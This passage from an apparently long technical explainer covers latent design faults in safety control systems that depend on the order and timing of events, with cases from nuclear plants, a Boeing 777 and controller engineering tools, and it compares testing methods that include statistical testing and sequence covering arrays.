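That is 5 in 10,000 for one train. The company put the chance that both spray trains would fail for ordinary reasons at about 26 in 10,000, roughly five times higher. It thought the timing fault was much less likely to stop both trains, because the two pumps' start times in earlier tests had differed by 90 to 500 milliseconds. Operators could also start the pumps by hand.

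Assuming a random arrival time is reasonable across all possible accidents but less so for any particular one, because the size of the break largely determines how fast pressure rises. In its risk calculation, the company treats the 5 in 10,000 as the chance of a break of the "right size", and for such a break the signal could arrive close to the dangerous interval every time. Still, small variations in the relays would affect the result, and the company doubted that anyone could demonstrate the failure repeatedly, even with sophisticated timing equipment.

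### Offsite power lost after the accident

Turkey Point's designers had considered that an accident and a power loss might happen at different times, but designers at some other plants had assumed that the two would happen either together or each on its own, not one after the other.

In May 1989 the owner of the Surry plant in Virginia reported such a gap. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17, Revision 1* (1994), the logic for loading Surry's diesel generators could handle an accident that happened at exactly the same time as a power loss. If the power failed after the accident, the generators could be overloaded.

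*Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA Accident*, a study for the NRC by Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, describes what happens when a loss of offsite power (LOOP) follows a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). When the accident begins, the sequencer starts connecting pumps to the grid supply. If grid power fails within the first few seconds, the generator takes over only the loads that are always connected. If it fails more than about 30 seconds later, many pumps are already connected, and the generator has to start them all together unless the logic disconnects them first.

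The study also describes ways for the control equipment itself to get stuck:

- Timers in the loading logic may need a reset before they can run again. If the power fails halfway through the first loading sequence, they can lock up, and the plant loses all automatic loading.
- Circuit breakers contain a circuit that stops them from opening and closing repeatedly. A rapid close, open and close again can trigger it, and the breaker then refuses to close. The authors thought operators unlikely to know how to reset it.
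- At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, engineers found that the equipment could start on grid power, disconnect because the voltage was low, and start again on the generators. That would delay the supply of water to the reactor by more than half a minute.

The timer and breaker problems clearly depend on order and timing, but it is less clear that every affected plant had a design fault. The NRC had not normally required owners to analyse any case except the simultaneous one. Some designs may therefore have met every specific requirement, and the gap may have been in the requirements.

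Opinions also differed on whether the sequence was likely enough to matter. An earlier NRC study had dismissed it, treating the power loss as independent of the accident, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 after an accident. The NRC's *Issue 171* rejects that assumption because an accident shuts the reactor down, and the sudden loss of its output can destabilise the grid or lower the voltage at the plant. A failed switchover from the plant's own generator to the grid supply would have the same effect.

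For its first estimate, the NRC multiplied three numbers:

core-damage frequency = *P*(power loss after accident) × *P*(damaging connection) × accident frequency

For Surry, the second term was 0.5 and the third 1.6 × 10⁻² per year. The result was 2.4 × 10⁻³ per year with a power-loss probability of 0.3, and 8 × 10⁻⁶ with a probability of 0.001. It therefore varied three-hundredfold depending on a probability that nobody knew well. The calculation also assumed that the damaging connection would destroy the emergency cooling beyond recovery. The agency gave the issue high priority in June 1995.

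Martinez-Guridi and colleagues then modelled the sequence in more detail and found that the risk varied about a hundredfold with the plant's design. It was highest where all the pumps start at once and the logic does not disconnect them before the generator takes over. The NRC later concluded that the issue contributed much less to risk than it had first thought, and closed it without new requirements.

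The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel, accepted that decision but said it was disappointed with the quality of the staff's assessments (*Reprioritization and Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue-171*, 1998). It wanted the staff to make sure that no plant was in a high-risk configuration. The staff had telephoned a limited number of plants and reviewed the safety reports of 20, and found adequate loading logic at all of them. The first estimate had covered 108 reactors, and the NRC thought that probably no more than 10% to 20% of them were in the worst condition. The staff's sample does not show how many of the remaining plants had the fault.

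### A Boeing 777 that used a failed sensor again

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Australia, when its instruments showed that it was flying too slowly and too fast at the same time. The aircraft pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned safely to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion.

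The unit contained six accelerometers, sensors that measure acceleration, so that it could keep working if one failed. The upset needed four events in order:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give high readings.
2. The unit detected the failure and stopped using that sensor.
3. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever the crew or mechanics shut down the aircraft's electrical system.
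4. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The unit excluded it, but brought accelerometer 5 back into its calculations for the flight controls.

A maintenance computer still held the record of the 2001 failure, but the unit's software did not check that record at startup. If both sensors had failed without a restart in between, the unit would have kept excluding the first one to fail. This fault is nearly the opposite of the one in the railway point, where the controller kept an old value that it should have discarded.

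The 777 fault also differs from the railway fault in that it needed two broken parts. But the unit was meant to tolerate broken parts. The aircraft was allowed to fly with one failed accelerometer, and the airline did not have to replace the unit after a maintenance message about an internal failure.

The error was present in every version of the software up to the one on the aircraft. In version 03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. No certification test had included a high-reading failure, a restart and a second large failure in that order. After the upset, US regulators ordered airlines to go back to version 03 until the manufacturer had a corrected version.

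The ATSB report also gives limited evidence about frequency. The manufacturer knew of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and no wrong output had been reported from any of them. Most accelerometers fail to a reading of zero, so reusing one would not have had the same effect. The order of events was therefore not enough on its own to cause an upset. One upset in five double failures is too small a sample to estimate a rate, but it shows that such a fault can escape notice even when most of its triggering sequence has occurred.

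A separate function in the flight computer made the upset less severe by comparing the unit's values with those from a backup. Boeing had concluded during development that the function was no longer needed, but left it in.

### Tools that load the wrong program

The sequence can also consist of an engineer's actions at a workstation. Invensys' *Product Alert Notice #22* (2011) concerns TriStation 1131, the software that engineers use to write programs for the company's Triconex safety controllers and load them. A list determines which programs the controller runs and in what order. Some programs could drop out of use or run twice after three steps:

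1. The engineer deletes several programs from the list.
2. The engineer puts them back.
3. The engineer loads only the changes into the controller, instead of the whole application.

The cause was the way the tool numbered programs. When an engineer removed a program from the list, the tool could give its number to another. A program that returned to the list could therefore get a different number from the one it still had in the controller. The tool did not count a change in the list as a change to the program, so a new number alone did not make it reload the program.

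A small invented example shows what could follow. The controller holds program P as number 1 and program Q as number 2. The engineer removes both, puts Q back first, then P, and also edits Q. The tool sends only Q, because only Q has changed:

| Number | Controller before | Engineer's project | Controller after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q (new) | Q (new) |
| 2 | Q (old) | P | Q (old) |

The controller now runs two versions of Q and never runs P, although the project on the engineer's screen lists both correctly. If P contained a shutdown function, the plant would have lost that function even though no part had broken. Loading the whole application would have renumbered everything and avoided the problem.

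In versions 4.6.x, the fault could also occur when an engineer changed the list, loaded the whole application into an emulator (a simulated controller for testing), and then loaded only the changes into the real controller. The full load renumbered the programs in the project but not in the real controller, so trying the program out first was one of the steps that caused the fault.

Invensys warned of potential harm to people, property and the environment. The notice reports no accident and does not give the number of affected plants. The company fixed the second route in version 4.7.0 and the first in version 4.9.0.

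Other vendor notices describe faults that resemble parts of the railway fault, although none is a confirmed case of a power loss combined with a change of mode. Rockwell Automation reports that interrupting an engineer's edit to a running program on its GuardLogix 5580 safety controller may cause a serious fault only later, at the next edit or when the power goes off and on again. Yaskawa recommends that users restart its safety controller after every change to the safety program and check that the program's checksum, a number calculated from its contents, is the same as before the restart. This would catch a controller that restarted with a different program.

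The most recent notice, Universal Robots' *Software error interferes with the Emergency Stop's removal of power* (2025), concerns the emergency stop on industrial robots. It covers all UR Series robots and some e-Series robots with certain software versions. The company found the error during internal testing and says it appears under unusual circumstances. That description is consistent with a fault that depends on history, but also with many other kinds of fault.

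Timing faults can also stop a plant unnecessarily. Rockwell Automation's *Trusted T8111 TMR Processor When Used in Dual Processor Redundant Configuration* (2018) describes how the exchange of signals between an active safety processor and its standby could become synchronised, so that the two stopped communicating. In some configurations, the active processor would then shut itself down to prevent both from becoming active, and this would stop the whole system. Rockwell Automation said that this was not a safety issue, but warned of a high impact on customers' processes.

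### The count from Finland

The largest published collection is VTT's set of 66 confirmed design issues. It comes from three Finnish nuclear projects: the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the design for a proposed reactor called Hanhikivi 1, and the replacement of control systems at the two older Loviisa reactors. VTT found the issues by model checking, the kind of computer search that also found the railway fault. Pakonen sorted them by the features of the fault or of the scenario that revealed it, and by the elements in the logic:

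| Feature or element | Issues | Share of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety action without a real demand | 22 | 33% |
| Exact timing, to the millisecond | 21 | 32% |
| Ill-advised or ill-timed human actions | 19 | 29% |
| Unlikely combinations or changes of measurements | 14 | 21% |
| Handling of invalid signals | 6 | 9% |
| Logic permanently frozen | 5 | 8% |
| Memory in the logic | 43 | 65% |
| Delay in the logic | 43 | 65% |
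| Feedback loop in the logic | 20 | 30% |

The categories overlap, so the first six rows add up to 87 although there are only 66 issues. For instance, the two-channel design in which an operator turns both inhibit switches at once counts under both exact timing and human actions. Adding the 32% for timing to the 29% for human actions would therefore count some issues twice.

The table does not give the number of sequence-dependent faults either. The 21 timing issues are a rough minimum, and the true number is probably higher because some faults depend on the order of events but not on exact timing, such as the alarm that an operator can acknowledge in advance. The number is lower than 66 because at least one fault in the collection (the design that starts and stops equipment together when its sensors disagree) depends only on the present inputs.

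The shares can still guide testing. Nearly a third of the issues involved people acting at the wrong moment, which suggests that testing this kind of logic against a list of process conditions alone is too narrow. The 22 unnecessary safety actions also matter, because engineers tend to test for unnecessary actions less often than for failures to act.

Most of the designs had already been through more conventional checks, such as testing, before VTT examined them, so the count consists largely of faults that those checks had missed. It largely leaves out the faults they had already found, which may have been mostly simpler. Some of the 66 led to design changes.

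### Why no rate per system follows

The 66 issues cannot be converted into a reliable rate because there is no suitable total to divide them by. Pakonen mentions a collection of hundreds of models and thousands of checked requirements from the Finnish projects. If "hundreds" meant 200, there would be about one issue for every three models; if 900, about one for every fourteen. Even an exact number of models would be hard to use, because a model may contain anywhere from a handful of blocks to more than a hundred, and engineers sometimes repeated the same faulty pattern in several functions.

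A count of faults is also different from a frequency of failures. If a system contains *n* faults that do not overlap, and the sequence that triggers fault *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times a year, then:

expected wrong outputs per year = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

VTT's count helps estimate *n*, but the values of *f* depend on how often people turn switches, controllers restart and measurements fluctuate in a real plant. These values can vary widely even within the same software. Given an accident signal, one of the two faults at Turkey Point had up to a 25% chance of blocking a sequencer, and the other had about a 0.05% chance of stopping a spray pump. A count would give both faults the same weight, although their probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 500.

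Operating records don't show how often such faults occur. Turkey Point's sequencers received four real signals in three years and failed once, but the self-test fault could not have appeared in at least three of the four, because the self-test was off or the plant had lost offsite power. A failure rate of one in four would therefore mean little, even for that plant. According to Pakonen, nuclear safety control systems fail so rarely in operation that analysts have trouble estimating the probability of software failure.

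That rarity may mean that few systems contain such faults or that the triggering sequences seldom occur, but it may also mean that people do not always recognise the failures for what they are. Until November 1994, the pump failure in May was recorded at Turkey Point as an intermittent problem that nobody could reproduce. That explanation would probably still stand if the second pump had started normally.

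## Can ordinary testing detect them?

Ordinary testing can detect a sequence-dependent latent fault only if a test happens to contain the triggering sequence and someone checks the output at the right moment. Each kind of test leaves out different sequences, and for most digital systems no practical test programme could cover every sequence.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test shows that a function works from the starting state the test's writers chose. These tests are good at finding a wrong setpoint, crossed wires or a missing function, because those faults appear whatever happened earlier. They can find a fault that depends on the order of events only if they include an order that triggers it, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of events.

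Suppose that twelve events can affect a piece of logic, including a power loss, a restart and a manual movement. The railway fault takes about six events: the point moves to B, the controller goes off, someone moves the point, the conflict begins, the controller returns and the conflict ends. If events can repeat, the number of sequences of six is:

12⁶ = 2,985,984

At five minutes per sequence, a team working day and night would need about 28 years to run the six-event list. Sequences of seven events would take about 340 years. An automatic rig that needed one second per sequence could run the six-event list in 35 days, but only with one fixed spacing between events. If the rig also tried ten intervals in each of the five gaps, it would need more than 9,000 years.

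These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. A fault triggered by three events in a certain order appears in many of the six-event sequences, so a team may find it long before testing them all. Testers can make use of this with sequence covering arrays, which are sets of test orders chosen to contain every ordering of a few events.

Even without sequences, the number of possible inputs can be too large to test exhaustively. Armstrong and Pissoort (2019), in *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, consider a system with four 8-bit measurements and sixteen switches, which has 2⁴⁸ input combinations. Testing each combination once, at 100 nanoseconds per test, would take about 326 days. Testing every ordered pair of combinations at the same speed would take about 250 trillion years.

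Armstrong and Pissoort add that nobody can extrapolate from the tested states of a digital system to the untested ones. That is a little too strong if engineers can read the program. If they see that the logic only compares a level with 100, they have good reason to expect the same result at 131 and 132. But they would be relying on their analysis of the program, because the tests alone would not justify that expectation.

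### Code coverage

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, for example every line, or every branch in both directions. Low coverage reveals code that nobody has tested. High coverage is much weaker evidence, as the alarm that an operator can acknowledge in advance shows. A tester might take that circuit through these steps:

| Step | Alarm condition | Acknowledge signal | "Acknowledged" latch | Alarm |
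|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | silent |
| 2 | on | off | off | sounds |
| 3 | on | on | on | silent |
| 4 | on | off | on | silent |
| 5 | off | off | off | silent |
| 6 | off | on | on | silent |
| 7 | off | off | off | silent |

Every output in the test is correct. The test turns the latch on and off, makes the alarm sound and stop, and covers all four combinations of the two inputs. It also covers every combination of inputs and latch state that the circuit can reach. It still misses the fault because the acknowledge signal is never already on when the alarm condition arises.

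Step 4 has the same inputs and latch value as the end of the faulty sequence, but the silence at step 4 is correct because the operator really has acknowledged the alarm. A tester therefore can't find the fault by checking more states. The tests omit the transition that would reveal it, in which the alarm condition comes on straight after step 6.

### Programs that pass their checks and fail in the plant

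Many checks examine a program without the equipment it will control. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks can miss. They asked six large language models to write PLC programs for 100 invented tasks, such as positioning a table or moving a workpiece. They ran the programs in a simulated plant, where each command changed the equipment's state and therefore the next sensor readings. They varied conditions such as a gripper's response time within stated limits, which gave 473 combinations of task and condition.

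Every program had to pass a basic check of its structure, inputs and outputs before the simulation. Among cases whose programs passed, the share that then failed the task or broke a safety rule ranged from 31% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 88% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.5 at 37%.

The basic check was weak, so these shares do not show how much a full acceptance test would miss. But stricter checks left a similar gap. In two more elaborate workflows, programs that a compiler had accepted still failed or broke a rule in 40% and 44% of cases.

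Kim and colleagues describe a failure that depends on timing. The program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. A tester with a fast gripper would see the program work every time.

Another program passed an automatic check of its logical properties and then got stuck. It was supposed to release a workpiece onto a receiver, but it first waited for the signal that the receiver already had the workpiece. The properties used in the check contained the same misunderstanding of the signal, so the program satisfied them. Acceptance tests can miss a fault in the same way when one engineer misreads a signal and writes both the program and the tests.

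The stuck program failed under all three of its test conditions, so its fault was not sequence-dependent, and *PLCWorld* does not report how many faults were. Its tests could not have found faults caused by memory from an earlier job, because Kim and colleagues reset the program's memory and the plant before each case. They also have not compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment. The results support testing a controller together with its plant, since the simulation exposed faults that checks of the program alone had missed.

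### Proof tests and the failure formula

The usual proof-test formula gives an average probability of failure on demand of λ*T*/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between tests. According to the 61508 Association, the formula assumes that hardware fails at random and at a constant rate, and that each test resets the probability of failure to zero. A design fault has no such rate because it is present from the first day, and a test that does not trigger it leaves it in place.

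A rough way to include the design fault is to add a second term, *q*, for the probability that a demand arrives in circumstances that trigger it:

PFD ≈ λ*T*/2 + *q*

Suppose that λ is one failure per million hours and that one demand in a hundred triggers the design fault. For two redundant channels tested at the same time, the 61508 Association replaces the first term with λ²*T*²/3, because both channels have to break. The second term stays the same if both channels run identical logic and go through the same events:

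| Arrangement | Broken parts | Design fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 0.0144 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0104 |
| Two identical channels, tested yearly | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |

The usual calculation gives only the "broken parts" column, where adding a second channel makes the system about 170 times more reliable. Including the design fault reduces that improvement to about 1.4 times.

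The 61508 Association uses the term "residual failures" for failures that neither self-tests nor proof tests reveal. Its formula for these failures replaces the test interval with the mission time, the time until someone replaces the device. But the formula still describes parts that start out sound and break later, so it does not cover design faults.

According to the 61508 Association, industry databases of failure rates often include more than random hardware failures, which tends to make their rates conservative. A rate taken from one may therefore cover some design faults, if they caused failures elsewhere that someone recorded. The formula would then be wrong in a different way, because it would predict that more frequent tests make those design faults less dangerous.

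### Finding a fault by chance

A proof test, or a larger test of several systems together, can still trigger a design fault by luck. If each test independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that *N* tests all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the team needs:

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The faults at Turkey Point give three realistic values of *p*:

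| Fault | *p* | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencer misses a signal from its own train | 1/4 | 11 |
| Sequencer misses a signal from the other unit | 1/16 | 47 |
| Spray pump gets too short a command | 0.0005 | 5,990 |

With one test a year, finding the first fault with this confidence would take 11 years, and finding the second would take 47. No plant's test schedule could reach that confidence for the third. A test can also expose a fault early by chance, as happened at Turkey Point, where the third recorded integrated test exposed the second fault.

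The formula assumes that the tests are random with respect to the fault, but plants usually repeat a written procedure, which makes results easier to compare and reduces mistakes. Suppose that the procedure always starts at the same point in the sequencer's sixteen-hour self-test cycle. If that point is vulnerable, the first test finds the fault; otherwise, all eleven tests miss it. The chance of finding the first fault in eleven tests is then still 25%, compared with 96% for eleven randomly timed tests.

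The same problem arises if technicians always switch off the self-test or restart the controller before a test, since *p* may then be zero. A plant could learn more from the same number of tests by varying when they start and, where it is safe, the order of their steps.

### Built-in self-tests

Self-tests are useful against broken parts because they run often, which shortens *T* in the formula λ*T*/2 from a year to hours or less. The NRC lists automatic self-tests among the features that can strengthen a plant's layers of defence.

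Most self-tests check whether the hardware matches the design, so they cannot detect a fault in the design itself. For example, a checksum can confirm only that the controller holds the program the engineer loaded, including any design fault in it. A watchdog timer, which acts when a program stops running properly, would not have detected the fault at the railway point, because the controller was running normally while it kept the point locked.

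Some self-tests, including those at Turkey Point, check how the logic responds to simulated events. But the Turkey Point tests did not cover a real signal arriving during a simulation, the condition that made the sequencers fail. A self-test would have difficulty testing its own interruption, so engineers have to test that from outside.

### Statistical testing

In statistical testing, engineers draw a large number of demands at random from a realistic description of how the system will be used, and count the failures. If there are none in *N* tests, the largest failure probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from setting (1 − *p*)ᴺ to 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the answer for large *N* is simple:

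*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the resulting numbers of tests. The times below assume five minutes per test on a single rig:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence | Time for the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 days |
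| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 104 days |

People disagree about the method partly because they have different reliability targets in mind. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that life-critical software would need far too much testing to be practical. At five minutes per test, one rig would take about 285 years to rule out a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that only relatively modest reliability levels can be justified scientifically. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For protection logic that must work in 999 out of 1,000 demands, running 3,000 automated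 tests is practical.

### A trial on a reactor's control system

A US trial shows what such a test involves. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested a digital controller of the kind used at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The controller runs a loop of pressurised water that passes through the reactor for experiments. If the loop's flow, pressure or temperature goes outside its limits, the controller has to trip the reactor, meaning shut it down. The trial had four steps:

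1. The team took 200 combinations of equipment failures from the reactor's existing risk assessment, all of which could require a trip.
2. They drew 10,000 cases from these, choosing the more frequent combinations more often, and varied the details at random. For example, a flow valve might take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
3. A computer model of the loop turned each case into a history of 14 sensor signals, with new values every 0.1 seconds.
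4. A test computer fed the signals to a controller running the same software as the one at the reactor, and recorded when it commanded a trip.

The first run was hard to interpret. It produced 964 early trips, 27 late ones and one apparent failure to trip. The team could not reproduce the apparent failure and attributed it to the test equipment. They then calibrated the equipment more carefully, removed artificial noise from the signals and ran all 10,000 cases again. This time 9,939 trips came within the expected period, 45 seemed late and 16 seemed early. Chu and colleagues traced the early and late trips to small inaccuracies in the modules that send and read the signals, and counted no software failures.

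The estimate starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Ten thousand successes then give a mean failure probability of 1/10,002, with a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000.

A test on this scale can find quite rare faults. If a fault appears in 5 of every 10,000 cases, like the spray-pump fault at Turkey Point, 10,000 random cases have only a 0.7% chance of missing it. But the cases have to be able to trigger the fault, and a rig that changes its signals every 0.1 seconds could miss one that depends on an interval of 60 milliseconds.

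The trial also could not have found a fault like the one in the railway point. The test computer ended each case with two seconds of signals that returned the controller to a state without alarms, so that every case started in the same state. This helped make the cases independent, as the statistics require, but it removed the effects of earlier events. The inputs to the controller's other functions stayed at fixed dummy values.

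A few power interruptions occurred during the tests, and Chu and colleagues suggest preventing them with an uninterruptible power supply. That makes sense for their purpose, but a team looking for restart faults would want to cut the power deliberately at many different moments.

The team concluded that the apparent failure in the first run came from the test equipment, and they may well be right. But a timing-dependent fault can also be impossible to reproduce, and because the test computer and controller were not synchronised, the same case could give the controller slightly different readings each time. One real failure in 10,000 cases would have doubled the average estimate.

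### Why the test sequences must be realistic

The limit of 3/*N* applies only to demands like the ones in the test. Suppose that 5% of real demands come shortly after a controller restart, and that none of the 10,000 test cases does. The tests then give no information about those demands. If the logic failed on all of them, its true failure probability would be at least 5%, although the calculation gives an upper limit of 0.03%.

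Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. Their example is software that routinely fails to perform its safety function when a certain combination of inputs puts it in maintenance mode. The records of past use omit this mode because it seems irrelevant to normal operation. A new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, and the software fails, even though the inputs are otherwise identical to those in the records.

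This condition is hard to meet for protection logic because engineers would need to know how often operators press buttons early, how often controllers restart and what maintenance staff do in the meantime. Risk assessments describe equipment failures in some detail, but they are less likely to include how quickly someone presses reset after an alarm.

### Years of operation

The same mathematics applies to operating experience, with records in place of tests. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system in a critical application because it has run for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. In principle, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million per hour, which requires 30 million hours.

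They reject the calculation for several reasons. They argue that the only plausible unit to count is a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, with all its inputs and their relative timing. Such a run will almost never occur twice, so nobody can show that future runs will resemble past ones. The calculation also requires runs to be independent, and they aren't if memory is left over from an earlier run. Their example is Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. A retained latch in a safety controller also carries information from one run to the next, on a smaller scale.

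The records also have to include every failure. At Turkey Point, the staff noticed the failure of May 1994 but attributed it to a faulty component, so a count of design failures made that summer would have been zero.

Hours of operation are usually the wrong measure for protection logic. A shutdown system may go years without a demand, and its record over that time mainly shows that it does not act when it shouldn't. Turkey Point's sequencers received four real signals in three years. Even if they had responded correctly to all four, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per demand would have been 53%. Combining records from many plants would provide evidence faster, but only if those plants used the same logic in the same way.

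### When a regulator accepts testing alone

The NRC has set out what it would take to rely on testing alone. Its 2024 guidance deals with common-cause failures, in which one design fault disables several redundant parts of a system. An applicant can rule out such a failure by testing if the tests cover:

- every possible combination of inputs, and every possible sequence of them;
- the whole range of every analogue input, including values above and below the normal range;
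- every path through the logic;
- every transition between modes of operation.

The tests must also check every output against a result specified in advance, and the tested system must accurately represent the installed one. Testers may leave out an input only if it is unused and the system can force it into a safe state. Applicants may propose another approach if they justify it.

Testing cannot cover every possible input sequence, because another input can always follow the last. In a small device with known memory, though, long sequences eventually repeat the same states and the same changes between them. The alarm circuit has two inputs, each on or off, which gives four combinations per cycle and 4³ = 64 possible sequences over three cycles, one of which reveals the fault. At ten seconds each, a technician could run all 64 in about eleven minutes.

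The NRC accepts that some relatively simple designs can be fully tested, which is the best case for ordinary testing and a good reason to keep protection devices simple. But it considers most digital systems too complex for this. Even the logic for the three maintenance switches has far too many states to test fully. Visiting each of its roughly 10¹⁵ reachable states once would take about 32 years at a million states per second.

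For the systems that cannot meet the testing criterion, the NRC accepts several other arguments:

- **Diversity within the system.** Different parts use different technology or logic, and each can perform the safety function without the others.
- **Other design measures.** One example is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state.
- **A separate backup.** This can be another automatic system, or operators acting by hand if they have enough time.
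- **An analysis of the consequences or the risk.** The applicant shows that the plant would stay within acceptable limits despite the failure, or that the failure adds little to the overall risk.
- **A qualitative assessment**, for less important systems only. It considers the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

Most of these arguments are about limiting the harm from a fault that nobody has found. Diversity would have helped at Turkey Point, where all four sequencers ran the same logic. If half had used a different design, the self-test fault would probably have affected only the other half.

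Separately written programs can still share a fault. The NRC lists identical requirements as one source of common-cause failure. Two teams could write different programs for the railway point and still make the same mistake if neither team's requirements mentioned that staff might move the point during an outage. Fault-tolerant software relies on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot measure its reliability at life-critical levels either.

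Shared tools are another weak point. The NRC requires that diverse parts not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Two controllers with different programs could both lose a shutdown function if engineers used the same faulty version of TriStation 1131 to load those programs.

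## Which test methods search for faults of order and timing?

Some test methods specify the order of events instead of leaving it to whoever writes the procedure. The best known uses a sequence covering array, a set of test orders in which every ordering of any *t* events appears at least once, possibly with other events in between. Testers usually set *t* to three or four.

### Building a small array

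Suppose that four things can happen to a protection system in any order:

- *a*: the controller restarts
- *b*: the operator presses reset
- *c*: a technician turns on an inhibit
- *d*: a measurement passes its limit

There are four ways to choose three of these events and six ways to order each choice, so a complete set of tests has to contain 24 three-event orders. Each test contains four of these orders, one for each event left out. The test *a d b c*, for example, contains *adb*, *adc*, *abc* and *dbc*. A complete set therefore needs at least 24/4 = 6 tests.

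To build the array by hand, a tester can start with *a d b c* and add only tests that bring four new orders. The test *a b c d* would be a poor second choice because it repeats *abc*. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a set that reaches the minimum:

| Test | Order of events | Three-event orders it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a d b c* | *adb, adc, abc, dbc* |
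| 2 | *b a c d* | *bac, bad, bcd, acd* |
| 3 | *b d c a* | *bdc, bda, bca, dca* |
| 4 | *c a b d* | *cab, cad, cbd, abd* |
| 5 | *c d b a* | *cdb, cda, cba, dba* |
| 6 | *d a c b* | *dac, dab, dcb, acb* |

The right-hand column contains each of the 24 orders exactly once. If the system fails only when a reset comes before a restart and the measurement passes its limit after both, test 2 contains that order.

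Tests that run events in random order also work, but less efficiently. Any three events are equally likely to occur in each of their 3! = 6 possible orders, however many other events the test contains. One random test therefore contains a given three-event order with probability 1/6, and *N* independent random tests all miss it with probability (5/6)ᴺ. A team needs 17 random tests for a 95% chance of including that order.

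Six events contain 120 possible orders of any three events. Ten random tests would miss about 19 of these orders on average, but NIST gives a set of ten tests that covers all 120.

### Why the number of tests grows slowly

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues introduced the arrays and a simple way to build them in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012). Their program generates many random sequences of the events, keeps the one that contains the most uncovered three-event orders, adds its reverse as another test, and repeats. The reverse is useful because it always covers as many new three-event orders as the original.

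Chee, Colbourn and colleagues (2013), in *Sequence Covering Arrays*, compared several ways of building them and often found smaller ones:

| Events | All possible orders | Three-event orders: Kuhn and colleagues | Three-event orders: smallest in Chee and colleagues | Four-event orders: Kuhn and colleagues | Four-event orders: smallest in Chee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 7 | 29 | 24 |
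| 6 | 720 | 10 | 8 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 9 | 72 | 55 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 12 | 134 | 92 |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 32 | 16 | 198 | 128 |
| 80 | 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 18 | 264 | 168 |

The slow growth follows from the 1/6 probability. If a random test contains a sixth of the remaining three-event orders on average, some test must contain at least a sixth of them. A program that always finds such a test leaves at most 5/6 of the orders after each step. With *n* events, there are fewer than *n*³ orders at the start, so the program has covered them all after about

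*N* = 3 ln *n* / ln(6/5) ≈ 16.5 ln *n*

tests. Doubling the number of events adds only about 11 tests to this limit, although it multiplies the number of three-event orders by about eight.

### A trial with five peripherals

Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on a mission-critical system whose details are confidential. Its operators boot a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five peripherals. Experience had shown that some peripherals might fail if their partner devices were missing at start-up. The eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and different enough to matter. Someone had to connect the devices by hand for each test, so running all 7,000 was not feasible.

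The team left out the boot step and started with a twelve-test array for the other seven. Six of the twelve tests were impossible because they ran the scan before opening the application. The team repaired two by swapping neighbouring steps, and replaced each of the others with several valid variants. (Such repairs can remove some of the orders that the array was meant to contain, so a team should count the coverage again afterwards.)

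The tests found several errors that the order of two events alone could not explain. Testing every two-event order takes only one sequence of all the events and its reverse, but those two tests would have missed these errors. Kuhn and colleagues thought conventional tests might have missed them too, but they did not run a comparison or report the number of errors.

### What an array leaves out

Each event in a sequence covering array occurs once per test, so the array cannot represent a pressure that rises twice or a button that someone presses twice. It does not specify the time between events, and because it places events one after another, it never makes two signals change in the same processing cycle. Testers also have to choose the starting state separately, because even a perfect array can miss a fault that appears only if a retained latch is already on.

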